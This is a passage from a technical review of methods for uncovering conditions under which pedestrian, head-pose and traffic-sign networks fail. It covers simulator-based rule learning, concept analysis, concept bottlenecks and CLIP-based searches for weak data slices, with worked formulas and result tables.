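| Head pose | IEE-Humans | 10 | 14.8% | 50.8% (33.4–66.0%) | 49.0% |
| Landmarks | IEE-Faces | 9 | 56.8% | 74.0% (60.8–98.0%) | 19.9% |

This tests a candidate condition because the new images, unlike those in a HUDD cluster, can include successes as well as failures. One landmark rule failed the test, with an error rate of 60.8% against 56.8% for random images, a difference that chance could explain. The other 25 rules had significantly higher error rates than random images.

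The rules differed a lot in how closely they matched the failures. The network failed on almost 94% of the images from the best head-pose rule, but only 20% of those from the weakest. Restricting the system according to the weakest rule would exclude four harmless cases for every dangerous one.

A higher error rate also doesn't show which part of a rule is responsible, because the 500 images differ from random ones in several ways at once. An engineer could test this more strictly in the simulator by keeping the face, lamp and camera fixed and turning only the head from 40 to 60 degrees. Fahmy and colleagues did not vary single parameters this way.

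### Conditions the simulator cannot render

HUDD produced 31 clusters for the three networks, but SEDE found rules for only 26. SEDE's genetic algorithm could not generate any matching images for four clusters, compared with five and eight for two existing algorithms. For one more cluster, it generated matching images but none on which the network failed, probably because the people in the photographs wore jewellery, which the simulator cannot draw.

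These gaps limit the search for unknown conditions. SEDE can discover an unlisted combination of settings and measure its effect, but its rules cannot include a factor that the simulator has no setting for. A failed search is still a useful warning, since it may mean that the simulator lacks something important. It would be worse if SEDE found a substitute for the missing factor, because its rule would then describe the wrong condition. For example, if a film of salt on the windscreen caused the errors, some combination of sun height and exposure might produce similar heatmaps.

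Even a factor that the simulator includes may vary too little. *UnrealEvent* (2026) describes simulated training data for cameras that record changes in brightness. All the pedestrians share one body model with a default appearance, so a rule learned from such a simulator could not include clothing or build. The vehicles come in six models. After further training on real data, the detector recovered much more of its performance on vehicles than on pedestrians.

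Some recent methods avoid a fixed list of parameters by using diffusion models, which learn what things look like from large image collections and generate images by gradually removing noise. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) describes HyNeA, which steers such a model towards images on which the tested network fails. HyNeA found 20–100% more relevant failures at comparable running time, for both image classification and object detection. These images might well include jewellery, but they come without the parameter values that PART needs to learn from.

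*AUTHENTICATION* (2025) uses captions to describe generated images on which a vehicle's detector fails. GPT-4o, a language model, receives each image with a heatmap overlaid and writes a caption about possible causes of the error. A caption can mention a factor that nobody had listed, but it gives no threshold. The factor remains a candidate until someone generates new images with and without it and compares the error rates.

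Generated images also lack the correct answers that a simulator provides. In *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth*, Attaoui and Pastore (2025) propose ORBIT, a method that searches for failures without them. It can mirror an image and check whether the network's output changes accordingly. On images of the surface of Mars, this search found failures about as severe as those found with correct answers. ORBIT still relies on a simulator, and the researchers name diffusion models as future work.

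### From simulated errors to real ones

Even if the simulator can render a condition, the network may react differently to a photograph of it. The last column of the error-rate table shows how large the difference can be. The landmark network failed on 57% of random simulated images but only 20% of real ones, while both head-pose networks did much worse on real images. Some of the difference may come from the faces and poses, which also vary between the sets, rather than from realism. Whatever the cause, an error rate from the simulator cannot be used directly in a risk estimate.

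Fahmy and colleagues tested the retrained networks on real photographs. For retraining, they combined 50 images generated from each rule with all the real fine-tuning images and 5% of the original simulated ones. For comparison, they retrained the same networks with equal numbers of simulated images either selected by HUDD or picked at random. The table gives the average accuracy over ten runs.

| Network | Before | Random images | HUDD's selection | Images from SEDE's rules |
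|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head pose, IEE-Faces | 51.65% | 44.33% | 45.80% | 56.15% |
| Head pose, IEE-Humans | 51.03% | 55.57% | 60.65% | 69.68% |
| Landmarks, IEE-Faces | 80.06% | 77.41% | 79.94% | 86.14% |

The largest gain was 18.65 percentage points, about nine more than with HUDD's selection. The IEE-Faces results are more informative about the rules, because random images from this simulator made both networks worse on real photographs, while images generated from the rules made them better. This suggests that the rules capture something relevant to the real errors.

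The evidence is limited. The researchers measured the gains on the same real test set whose errors the rules describe. In the head-pose experiments, all 500 test photographs show the same person. Retraining evaluates all of a network's rules together, so it cannot confirm any single rule. The head-pose photographs came with measured angles, so the researchers could have checked a rule's angle range directly by comparing error rates on photographs inside and outside it, but they do not report doing so. They had no road images, so SEDE remains untested on pedestrians and traffic.

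The effects of low sun may well differ between simulation and reality. *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (Dolgov, 2026) describes a similar problem with a network that estimates a satellite's orientation. The simulated training images lacked the bright highlights, hard shadows and sensor saturation common in real ones. More data and better features reduced the rotation error on simulated images from 1.65 to 1.03 radians, but changed it by only 0.05 radians on real images under a harsh lamp. A road simulator with the same omissions could easily miss the effect of glare on a pedestrian detector.

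One response is to make simulated images more realistic before testing. *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (Attaoui, Pastore and Briand, 2024) starts with a map from the simulator that labels each pixel as road, car, person and so on. A generative network trained on photographs of European cities then turns the map into a street scene. Retraining on these scenes improved a road-scene network's accuracy by eight percentage points. However, the map contains no information about light, so this version cannot test whether low sun causes a miss. ORBIT translates the simulator's image instead of the map and might preserve the lighting, but its tests covered only Mars scenes.

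A more direct check is to find the condition in real recordings and measure the errors there. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) describes a scene in Scenic, a programming language for traffic scenarios, and searches a labelled dataset for matching images. The search found between 0 and 58 matches for each of five scenarios among 700 images from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. Eight of the 58 were wrong because the labels put a pedestrian in the wrong place. *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) extends the search to events in video, such as a car changing lanes to avoid a stationary one.

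Both papers evaluate only the search, not whether a simulated failure also occurs in the matching recordings. To check a SEDE rule against recordings, engineers would need labels for every property in the rule. The nuScenes labels used in 2021 covered only the position, heading and type of each object, so the sun's height would have to come from the time and place of the recording. Rare conditions would also produce few matches. Two of the five scenarios had only two matching images each, which might show that a failure can happen but are too few to estimate an error rate.

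## Concept analysis of pedestrian and traffic-sign networks

HUDD's users must describe in their own words what a cluster of images has in common, and SEDE can only use properties that its simulator has settings for. With concept analysis, an engineer starts with a word such as "leg" and checks whether the network's output is consistent with it.

Much of this work on road perception comes from KI Absicherung (roughly, "safeguarding AI"), a German research project funded by the federal economics ministry. Its partners wanted to make the safety of AI functions in automated driving provable, and chose pedestrian detection in single camera or lidar frames as their test case. Gesina Schwalbe, a researcher at the car supplier Continental, presented the project's reasoning in *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD* (2023). The reasoning follows much the same chain as ISO 21448,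 with snow as an example of a triggering event.

Many safety requirements use everyday notions, for example that eyes usually belong to an obstacle. Schwalbe (2022) explains in the doctoral thesis *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance* that a typical detector has outputs for only a few classes, such as "person" and "car", and none for eyes. Concept analysis adds the missing outputs to a trained network without changing the network itself.

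### Locating "leg" in a detector

A simple concept classifier states whether a leg appears somewhere in the image. To find out where, Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, apply a linear model at every position p of one layer:

s(p) = σ(w · a(p) + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The weights w and offset b work as in the simple classifier, but a(p) lists only the activations at position p. The function σ turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. Suppose a layer has three activations per position, with values 2, 0 and 1, and the weights for "leg" are 1.5, −1 and 0.5 with an offset of −2. The result is 1.5 and the score is 0.82, a fairly confident prediction that this position shows a leg.

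Training uses images with labelled legs and adjusts only w and b. The weights w form the concept vector. This vector is perpendicular to the plane that separates "leg" activations from all others (Schwalbe and Schels, 2020, *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*).

Schwalbe and Schels looked for digits inside a traffic-sign classifier. They had to give the linear concept model a window of 3 × 4 positions, because the lower halves of "3" and "5" look the same. They scored the results by overlap, which is the total area covered by both the predicted and the labelled masks, divided by the total area covered by either. A perfect match scores 1. With one common training objective, the overlap for "3" was 0.47 when they first trained the weights on a balanced set of windows, and 0.09 when they didn't. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the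 network lacks the concept, because the concept model may have been poorly trained.

Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid trained concept models for eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles on two object detectors, Mask R-CNN and the smaller EfficientDet D1. The images came from MS COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The overlap between predicted and labelled areas for Mask R-CNN ranged from 0.18 for wrists to 0.44 for eyes, and EfficientDet scored lower on every part. Mask R-CNN scored 0.33 for legs, so a predicted leg area of the right size would cover only about half of the true one. Some of the mismatch may come from the labels, which the researchers derived from marked points on the body rather than from exact outlines.

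### Body parts without a person

With these extra outputs, an engineer can check the rule that a body part must belong to a detected person. Schwalbe and colleagues express it in fuzzy logic, where a statement can be partly true. In one version, the truth of "A implies B" is 1 − A + A·B. The rule is therefore violated to the degree

M(p) = A(p) · (1 − B(p))

where A(p) is the confidence that position p shows one of the listed body parts, and B(p) is the detector's confidence in a person box that covers p. If there is no box, B(p) is 0.

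Suppose a pedestrian stands behind a parked car. At one position, the concept models give "arm" a score of 0.8 and "leg" a score of 0.05. Fuzzy logic combines them into A = 0.8 + 0.05 − 0.8 · 0.05 = 0.81. If the detector draws no box, M is also 0.81, well above an alarm threshold of 0.5. If it draws a box with a confidence of 0.9, M is about 0.08. The miss can be found without labeling the image, although training the concept models required labeled body parts.

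The scores can also help engineers identify the triggering condition. If the concept models find an arm but no leg nearby, the legs may be hidden, so "pedestrian with legs hidden by a parked car" becomes a candidate condition. The leg model misses many visible legs, so an engineer still has to check the image and then compare the miss rates with and without this condition.

The formula can only catch misses where information about the body reached the examined layer but did not lead to a detection. If low sun reduces a pedestrian to a dark outline and the layer contains no information about arms or legs, A is close to 0, and so is M, whether or not the detector misses the person.

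### What the rule found on two detectors

Schwalbe and colleagues tested the rule on other MS COCO images. They averaged M over windows of 33 × 33 pixels, each about as tall as a typical head, and used the highest average as the image's alarm score. An image counted as faulty if missed parts of people filled at least half of any such window.

A faulty image had a higher alarm score than a sound one in about 63% of comparisons for Mask R-CNN and 70% for EfficientDet. Guessing would give 50%. For single pixels, the figures were 83% and 85%, but many of those pixels are probably easy background.

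A single rule can uncover a substantial proportion of detection errors, as the paper concludes, but flagging every image would uncover all of them. The F1 score is a fairer measure because it combines the share of alarms that are correct (precision) with the share of faulty images that the rule catches (recall). The best F1 score for Mask R-CNN was 0.47, while flagging every image would score 0.43, given that 27.7% of images were faulty. The best score for EfficientDet was 0.76, but its other results suggest that close to 60% of its images were faulty, in which case flagging every image would score about 0.74.

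The rule is more useful with a strict threshold. On EfficientDet, it could detect at least 10% of the faulty images while at least 95% of its alarms were correct. An engineer with a large collection of unlabelled images could use it to gather a sample of mostly genuine misses. Precision would probably be lower for a better detector on driving data, where misses are rarer.

The researchers also inspected the images with the most serious violations and found three patterns:

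- Mask R-CNN sometimes drew too small a box around people whose bodies were visually divided, either by an object or by their own limbs.
- It seemed to confuse features of people with those of animals and puppets.
- EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly covered, for example by an object or the edge of the image.

These candidate conditions are described in plain words, and the puppets were not on any list of concepts. However, people identified the conditions by looking at pictures that the rule had preselected. The paper does not compare error rates with and without each pattern, and everyday photographs are a poor substitute for road scenes.

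Conversely, a second rule flags detected people for whom no body parts were detected. Such false detections matter because a car may brake for a pedestrian who isn't there. They made up only 1.6% of Mask R-CNN's predictions, and the rule's best F1 score was only 0.25.

### Detectors built around body parts

Because a concept model cannot show that a finished detector uses the concept, some researchers build concepts into the network itself.

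In *Reevaluating the Safety Impact of Inherent Interpretability on Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Feifel, Bonarens and Köster used prototypes, which are reference vectors that the network learns during training. The closer the activations at a position are to a prototype, the higher the network's confidence that a pedestrian is centred there. The researchers wrote six requirements for the detector and traced each to particular layers, prototypes or pieces of code. They borrowed this practice from DO-178C, an aircraft software standard under which developers trace every requirement to the code that fulfils it. The tracing gives an assessor specific components to check, but the prototypes have no names, and Feifel concedes in *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks* (2025) that it is hard to tell what distinguishes one from another.

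The detector in Feifel's thesis uses named concepts instead: head, torso, arm and leg. Each has a vector c, and the network computes the squared distance between c and the activations z at every position:

Δ = Σₖ (zₖ − cₖ)²

A small distance between the activation at a position and the vector for a body part gives a high probability that the position shows that body part. Training pulls the activations of labelled heads towards the "head" vector and pushes those of other body parts and the background away from it.

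The separation between body parts and background then provides measurable evidence for a safety argument. On a scale from −1 to 1, it was 0.91 for the concept-based detector and −0.19 for a similar detector without this training. A version of the score less sensitive to outliers gave 0.85 and 0.52. The improvement is expected because the training directly optimises these distances.

Feifel also changed the images' brightness, contrast, saturation and hue and measured the separation again. Hue had the largest effect, lowering the strictest score by 0.11. Brightness had no effect, but the training had already included brightness changes. Engineers could use a similar test to measure how a suspected condition affects the network's internal representation. But low sun does more than brighten an image evenly, and the score measures how well the network separates body parts, not the share of pedestrians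 it misses.

Body parts and detections are also less closely linked than the name "concept-based pedestrian detection" suggests. A parallel branch of the network predicts the boxes, and no module assembles heads, arms and legs into a pedestrian. Simple rules can check whether a box contains at least one body part, but a correct map of body parts doesn't explain why a box is missing.

### Traffic signs through a concept bottleneck

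In a concept bottleneck model, every decision has to pass through the concepts, so there is no such parallel branch. Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues built one for German traffic signs in *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation* (2024). Its first network predicts whether each of 43 concepts is present, covering the sign's colours, shape, digits and symbols. A second network uses only these predictions to assign the sign to one of 43 classes. For a roadworks sign, the first network should detect a white background, a red border, a triangular shape and a construction-site symbol.

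Developers can then divide the requirement "detect roadworks signs" into smaller ones, such as a minimum detection rate for the construction-site symbol. The answers also help developers analyse errors. The best version of the model missed one roadworks sign. It recognised the white background, red border and triangle but not the symbol, and the remaining features match a yield sign. Among 12,630 test images, all 285 misclassified signs had at least one wrong concept. The model classified another 57 signs correctly despite a wrong concept.

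The researchers propose simple checks while the car is driving, such as requiring every sign to have exactly one main colour and one shape. These checks would catch a priority-road sign for which the network recognised neither. They would miss the roadworks sign that the network missed, because the network's wrong answers describe a valid yield sign. They would also miss the example with the most wrong concepts, an ice warning in a badly degraded image. The network got seven concepts wrong, but its answers together described a valid "keep right" sign.

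A bottleneck shows which concept failed but not why. The network could miss a symbol because of dirt, blur or distance. Costa de Araujo and colleagues suggest shadow, partial covering and a dark background as causes of individual errors, but they inferred these by looking at the images, much as a HUDD user would.

The table compares each network's error rate with that of a similar network without concepts or prototypes. The error measure varies between rows, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

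| Network | Measure and test data | Conventional | With prototypes or concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian detector with four prototypes | Average miss rate, real street scenes | 14.90% | 13.78% |
| Pedestrian detector with body parts, MDLA feature extractor | Average miss rate for clearly visible people in the foreground, synthetic scenes | 2.71% | 2.44% |
| The same, HRNet feature extractor | As above | 3.24% | 3.38% |
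| Traffic-sign classifier with bottleneck | Misclassified signs, real photographs | 0.94% | 2.66% |

The prototype detector did better than a simplified conventional detector, but the full conventional detector had a miss rate of only 11.0%. Adding body-part concepts caused little or no loss of accuracy. When Feifel trained the networks only on synthetic images and tested them on real ones, the concepts lowered the miss rate from 11.74% to 9.98%. Both rates are far above the 0.24% that the conventional detector achieved after training on labelled real images.

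The bottleneck almost tripled the average error rate across 50 training runs. Costa de Araujo and colleagues attribute this partly to the yes-or-no answers, which discard information. Passing on probabilities would improve accuracy, but the probabilities can carry unintended information to the second network, so the concepts would no longer fully explain the decision. The researchers also doubt that the approach transfers easily to pedestrians, whose defining features are much subtler than those of a traffic sign.

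### Relevance outside the pedestrian

A detector may also rely on things that are not part of the pedestrian. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2022) reports that an ordinary heatmap rarely makes this clear, because for detectors it typically resembles the predicted box. The paper's method, L-CRP, produces a separate heatmap for each concept that contributed to a detection. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation but follows only the relevance that passes through selected internal units. A concept with little overall relevance can then be visible, even if it lies outside the box.

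Dreyer and colleagues used these maps to expose context bias, which is a network's reliance on an object's surroundings. They applied L-CRP to detectors such as YOLOv6 and to networks that label every pixel, using images from Cityscapes (a collection of street scenes) and two general photo collections. They also compared how faithfully several ways of assigning relevance to concepts reflect the network's computation.

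If the map for one concept highlights the stripes of a zebra crossing whenever the detector finds a pedestrian, "pedestrian away from a marked crossing" would be a candidate triggering condition, even if nobody had listed it and the detector had not yet missed anyone. This is an advantage over methods that start from observed errors. However, context often helps a detector, so relevance outside the pedestrian's bounding box is not a fault in itself. To test the candidate, an engineer would have to remove the stripes from the scene and see whether the detector still finds the pedestrian.

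### Glare is not a body part

The body-part rule, Feifel's detector and the bottleneck all depend on a predefined list of concepts. The lists describe what the network should recognise, but a triggering condition is often something that interferes with recognition. A list of heads, torsos, arms and legs does not include glare, fog or a film of salt on the windscreen. These might show up indirectly as a drop in the scores for all body parts, but many conditions could cause the same drop.

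An engineer could add "glare" to the list, since concept analysis also works with textures and properties of a whole scene. This requires images with and without glare, so somebody must already suspect that glare matters. The concept model could then sort unlabelled images by glare and help measure its effect on the miss rate, but it would not reveal a new factor.

Unsupervised concept discovery tries to do without the list. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing Similar Semantics Inside CNNs*, use a method called ICE, which looks for recurring patterns in a layer's activations. It arranges the activations in a table V, with one row per image position and one column per internal channel, and approximates it as a product:

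V ≈ S · P

All entries of S and P must be zero or positive. Each row of P is a discovered concept, and S records how strongly each concept is present at each position. For example, a position with activations (4, 2, 3) could be twice the concept (2, 1, 0) plus the concept (0, 0, 3). The engineer chooses only the number of concepts, then views the image regions where each concept is strong and names it.

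The researchers applied ICE to three object detectors with different architectures. They obtained patterns from image patches of people without using body-part labels, then named these patterns "legs", "head" and "torso". Similar concepts appeared at similar relative depths in all three networks. An engineer might therefore be able to reuse some of the concept names when a supplier replaces the detector, although two networks with similar concepts can still fail under different conditions.

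This setup would be unlikely to reveal a rare condition. ICE extracts the most frequent patterns, and Mikriukov and colleagues used ten per layer for the everyday photographs. They also selected images in which people filled at least 20,000 pixels, which excludes distant pedestrians. They wanted to compare networks, so they did not look for patterns that are more common in missed pedestrians than in detected ones. Looking for such patterns would be closer to a search for triggering conditions, but it would again require known errors.

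### Whether people recognise the concept

The engineer sees each discovered concept as a set of image snippets, and somebody has to work out what the snippets share. In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, Müller (2025) tested how people judge such sets. Thirty-three participants saw railway scenes that an AI had supposedly classified as dangerous or not dangerous. Each scene came with five snippets meant to show what the AI had recognised. Participants rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100, although there was no AI and Müller had put the snippets together by hand.

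| Type of explanation | Snippets for a person walking on the tracks | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | People walking on tracks | 62.8 |
| Generalised | People doing various things on tracks | 54.8 |
| Wrong action | People standing on tracks | 56.6 |
| Wrong relation to the tracks | People walking on, beside or away from tracks | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant | People with similar clothing, no tracks | 31.9 |

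Participants noticed when the snippets ignored the tracks, but they rated a sensible generalisation no higher than a consistent mistake about what the person was doing. *When more precision is worse*, a 2026 follow-up, objects that a person's action may affect how dangerous the situation is, so participants may have had good reason to mark down a concept that ignored it. This could explain why generalised concepts scored lower than precise ones, but not why they scored no better than wrong ones.

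Participants' names for the concepts are more relevant to finding unknown conditions. The irrelevant sets shared a surface feature, such as an umbrella, sunglasses or a dark coat, and an unlisted triggering condition could easily be a feature of this kind. Only 42% of the participants' labels for these sets mentioned any surface feature, and some were just "person". Participants in the SAFE experiment did much better, but they could choose from a prepared list. Müller's participants came from a university's volunteer pool and were not looking for the cause of an error, so safety engineers might do better.

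## Searching image attributes for weak slices: the Systematic Weakness Detector

Many of Müller's participants overlooked the umbrella or dark coat that a set of images had in common. The Systematic Weakness Detector avoids this problem by starting with attributes that safety experts list, such as "dark clothing" or "partly hidden". It then searches for weak slices, which are combinations of these attributes under which the network errs unusually often.

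Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), at the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, present the Systematic Weakness Detector in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*. The method describes the network's errors over a whole test set instead of explaining one image at a time. Unlike HUDD, it also counts the network's successes.

### From a list of attributes to a ranking

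The method has four steps:

1. Experts choose attributes from the ODD. For pedestrians, the researchers used age, gender, skin colour, clothing colour, blur, size and, where the dataset recorded it, occlusion.
2. CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, labels each pedestrian. It converts images and text into vectors that a program can compare. The method crops a pedestrian out of the image, compares the crop with a description of each option, such as bright or dark clothing, and uses the closest description as the label.
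3. The tested network processes the images, and the method records whether it found each pedestrian.
4. SliceLine, a search algorithm for tables, calculates the error rate for every attribute and every pair of attributes, then ranks them.

The ranking uses the score

score = 0.95 · (e_S − e_D) / e_D − 0.05 · (n_D − n_S) / n_S

where e_S and n_S are the error rate and number of pedestrians in the slice, and e_D and n_D are the same figures for the whole dataset. The first term rewards a high error rate and the second penalises small slices. Suppose 1% of the pedestrians stand in front of a low sun, and the detector misses 50% of them but only 2.5% of all pedestrians. The score is 0.95 · 19 − 0.05 · 99 = 13.1, which is high. However, the search ignores slices with less than 1% of the data, so it would drop the same condition if it affected only 0.5% of the pedestrians.

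Nine yes-or-no attributes give 18 single-attribute slices and 144 pairs, for a total of 162 slices. The search went no further than pairs, so if a miss requires low sun, a wet road and a pale coat together, the search can detect it only through a raised error rate in one of the pairs.

### Correcting for wrong labels

CLIP often mislabels pedestrians who are badly lit or partly hidden. Gannamaneni and colleagues checked 60 crops for each label by hand. In the Cityscapes street-scene dataset, "adult" was right 99% of the time but "dark skin" only 55%.

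Wrong labels make a weakness look smaller than it is. Suppose the detector misses 30% of the pedestrians in crops labelled "low sun" and 10% of those in the rest. The "low sun" labels are right 60% of the time, and the labels on the other crops are right 95% of the time. Let x be the true miss rate in low sun and y the true miss rate otherwise. Each observed rate is then a mixture of the two:

0.30 = 0.60x + 0.40y

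0.10 = 0.05x + 0.95y

Solving for x gives

x = (0.30 · 0.95 − 0.10 · 0.40) / (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.245 / 0.55 ≈ 0.445

The true miss rate in low sun is about 44.5%, and y is about 8.2%. The general formula replaces 0.30 and 0.10 with the two observed error rates, and 0.60 and 0.95 with the shares of correct labels, p and q. The correction divides the observed gap between the two groups by p + q − 1, so the gap of 20 percentage points in the example becomes about 36.

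The correction fails if p + q is close to 1, because the labels then carry almost no information. The method would divide by a number near zero and could make a chance difference look like a weakness, so it discards such slices.

The correction also fails if CLIP and the detector tend to make mistakes on the same images. The two equations assume that the detector's miss rate in real low sun doesn't depend on whether CLIP recognises it, and likewise for crops without low sun. Suppose CLIP also applies "low sun" to pedestrians in the glare of headlights, and the detector misses 45% of these but only 20% of the pedestrians in real low sun. The observed rate is still 0.60 · 20% + 0.40 · 45% = 30%. If the rate in the remaining crops is again 10%, the correction still gives 44.5%, more than twice the true 20%. The full formula by Gannamaneni and colleagues has extra terms for this dependence, but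 they omit these in practice because estimating them would take too much manual labelling.

### Hats and other known weaknesses

The researchers first tested the method on an artificial table with 200,000 rows, nine yes-or-no attributes and planted errors. They then corrupted the attribute labels to three degrees, with 100 runs for each. With good labels, the method found practically the same weak slices as a search with perfect labels. With worse labels, the observed error rates understated the weaknesses, while the corrected rates were either close or too high. The method still found most of the weak slices, along with some false ones. However, the researchers corrupted the labels at random, so the independence assumption held by design, and the test confirms only that the correction works when this assumption is true.

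The second test used CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity portraits with human labels for 40 attributes. The tested network had to recognise that each picture showed a person, and it failed on 5.6% of them. The seven highest-ranked slices all involved hats, probably because the network treated the hat as the main object and classified the picture as an "artifact". The table compares the error rates based on CLIP's labels with the true rates based on the human labels.

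| Wearing a hat and... | Images (human labels) | Observed error rate | Corrected | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no beard | 6,267 | 33% | 69% | 51% |
| not smiling | 6,476 | 36% | 60% | 45% |
| female | 2,947 | 38% | 61% | 69% |
| young | 6,937 | 34% | 54% | 50% |
| no eyeglasses | 8,417 | 33% | 54% | 45% |
| no goatee | 8,284 | 33% | 53% | 46% |
| not bald | 9,795 | 32% | 51% | 44% |

The observed rates were all too low, by 16 percentage points on average. The corrected rates were off by about 10 points and mostly too high, which Gannamaneni and colleagues consider the safer direction. The correction also removed a false lead, the slice "wearing a hat, pale skin", which had ranked first without it although CLIP can hardly recognise pale skin in these pictures.

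The seven slices amount to one discovery, since the second attribute often adds little. "Not bald", for instance, describes most people.

### Weak slices in pretrained driving models

The researchers then examined two publicly available networks for street scenes. They tested a Faster R-CNN detector on BDD100k, a dataset of driving images that includes many night scenes, and they tested SETR, which labels every pixel, on Cityscapes. The table lists the five highest-ranked slices for each network.

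| Network and data | Slice | Pedestrians | Corrected error rate | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100k | Not blurry, partly hidden | 319 | 22.1% | 5.7% |
| | Not blurry, dark clothing | 508 | 21.0% | 5.7% |
| | Not blurry, adult | 466 | 14.7% | 5.7% |
| | Not blurry | 773 | 12.6% | 5.7% |
| | Not blurry, male | 582 | 12.6% | 5.7% |
| SETR, Cityscapes | Dark skin, adult | 690 | 10.5% | 1.5% |
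| | Dark skin, dark clothing | 591 | 9.2% | 1.5% |
| | Dark skin, female | 349 | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| | Dark skin, not blurry | 766 | 7.8% | 1.5% |
| | Dark skin | 997 | 5.9% | 1.5% |

The BDD100k results are doubtful. All five slices include "not blurry", and it would be strange for the detector to miss sharp pedestrians more often than blurry ones. CLIP's "not blurry" label was right only 48% of the time and its "blurry" label 71%, so the correction divides the observed gap by 0.48 + 0.71 − 1 = 0.19, which magnifies it more than fivefold. Judging from the published figures, the observed gap was only about two percentage points, which could well be chance among some 2,240 pedestrians. Hidden people and dark clothing reached the top five only in combination with "not blurry", though it is plausible that the detector struggles with both.

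The Cityscapes results are stronger, because the correction only doubles the observed gap. But CLIP was wrong about 45% of the crops it labeled "dark skin", perhaps because some of these people were standing in shadow. If SETR also misses people in shadow more often, the independence assumption fails and the slice partly measures poor lighting. A developer might then collect more images of people with dark skin when the network needs more images of people in shadow.

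A third network came from an industrial partner in the railway sector. It failed on 64% of all pedestrians in RailSem19, a set of railway scenes, and on 87% of the 541 in the "young" slice. For the 173 in the "young, dark skin" slice, the paper reports a corrected error rate of 100%. But the performance drop it reports implies an error rate of about 110%, which suggests that the correction overshot and the result was capped at 100%.

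None of these slices involves the sun, the weather or the road, because the experts' list covered only the pedestrians. The researchers also removed small pedestrians, partly because neither CLIP nor people could label them reliably. This excludes many distant pedestrians, whom a fast car needs to detect early.

Such conditions have also been measured without CLIP. For the master's thesis *Safety Analysis of Deep Learning based 2D Pedestrian Detectors*, Smajić (2022) worked with Volkswagen to test 21 factors on six detectors, using simulated and real images. The factors included fog, time of day and wet roads, as well as properties measured from the pixels. Sixteen limited performance, and occlusion and a weak outline against the background were among the most harmful. Lens flare was one of the five that made no clear difference. Low sun could still be a triggering condition, because Smajić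 judged each factor separately, using correlation graphs, and real glare may be worse than simulated flare.

### When the attribute is not the cause

Even with perfect labels, the attribute that defines a weak slice may merely correlate with the real cause. Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023) tested this on 24,424 simulated pedestrians in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*. The simulator used a limited set of pedestrian models, and the tested network outlined models 9 and 23 least accurately. The researchers paired each pedestrian of a weak type with the most similar pedestrian of a strong type, matching them on distance, visibility, size and position in the image. They then used the overlap score, from 0 to 1, to compare how well the network's outlines matched the true ones.

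| Comparison with model 26, the strongest | Difference in average overlap | Difference after matching |
|---|---|---|
| Model 9 | 0.18 | −0.03 |
| Model 23 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

Matching removed the whole difference for model 9, so its appearance was probably not the problem. Pedestrians based on model 9 were more often in difficult situations, so adding more training images of it would be an inefficient remedy. The difference for model 23 remained after matching, which makes its appearance a likely cause.

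An engineer could apply the same check to low sun by matching pedestrians in low sun with others of similar size, clothing and visibility, then seeing whether the higher miss rate remains. However, matching only accounts for recorded attributes, so an unrecorded one, such as a film of salt on the windscreen, could still mislead the engineer. The 2023 test also left out pedestrians whom the network missed entirely, which are the most dangerous cases.

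### Searching without a list

The Systematic Weakness Detector cannot find a factor that the experts left out. Several older methods search for groups of errors without any list.

Spotlight, which d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021) describe in *The Spotlight*, uses the activations x of the tested network's last hidden layer. It places a "spotlight" with centre μ among them and gives each image i the weight

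kᵢ = max(1 − τ(xᵢ − μ)², 0)

Images near the centre have a weight close to 1 and distant ones have a weight of 0. Spotlight adjusts the centre μ and the width, set by τ, to make the weighted average error as large as possible, while keeping the total weight above a minimum so that it can't focus on a few odd images. For a network that classified faces by gender, it found groups of faces in profile, young children and faces in shadow. The dataset had no labels for profile views or shadows, so Spotlight can find unlabelled factors, but people had to look at the images to name them.

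DOMINO and SVM-FD also describe the weak slices they find. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) clusters images by their CLIP vectors and the network's errors, then looks for text whose vector fits each cluster. In 1,235 tests with known weak slices, DOMINO found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and produced the exact name in 35% of the tests. SVM-FD, from *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (Jain, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022), trains a linear classifier to separate a network's errors from its successes in CLIP's vector space, then picks the caption furthest on the error side. In a test with 20 image classes, each with one subtype made artificially rare, the caption for the rare subtype ranked first for 80% of the classes. But SVM-FD still needs a prepared list of captions to choose from.

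Gannamaneni and colleagues compared the top group from each method on the CelebA portraits:

| Method | Images in top group | Error rate | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOMINO | 11,726 | 62% | "a photo of the vocalist person", "a band photo of a person" and similar |
| Spotlight | 4,050 | 92% | None |
| SVM-FD | 2,642 | 43% | "a photo of a person wearing a hat" |

All three groups contained many errors, but Gannamaneni and colleagues found it hard to say what distinguished them from the other images. The groups also overlapped little with the true hat slices, scoring between 0.11 and 0.32. The researchers conclude that their method gives developers more to act on.

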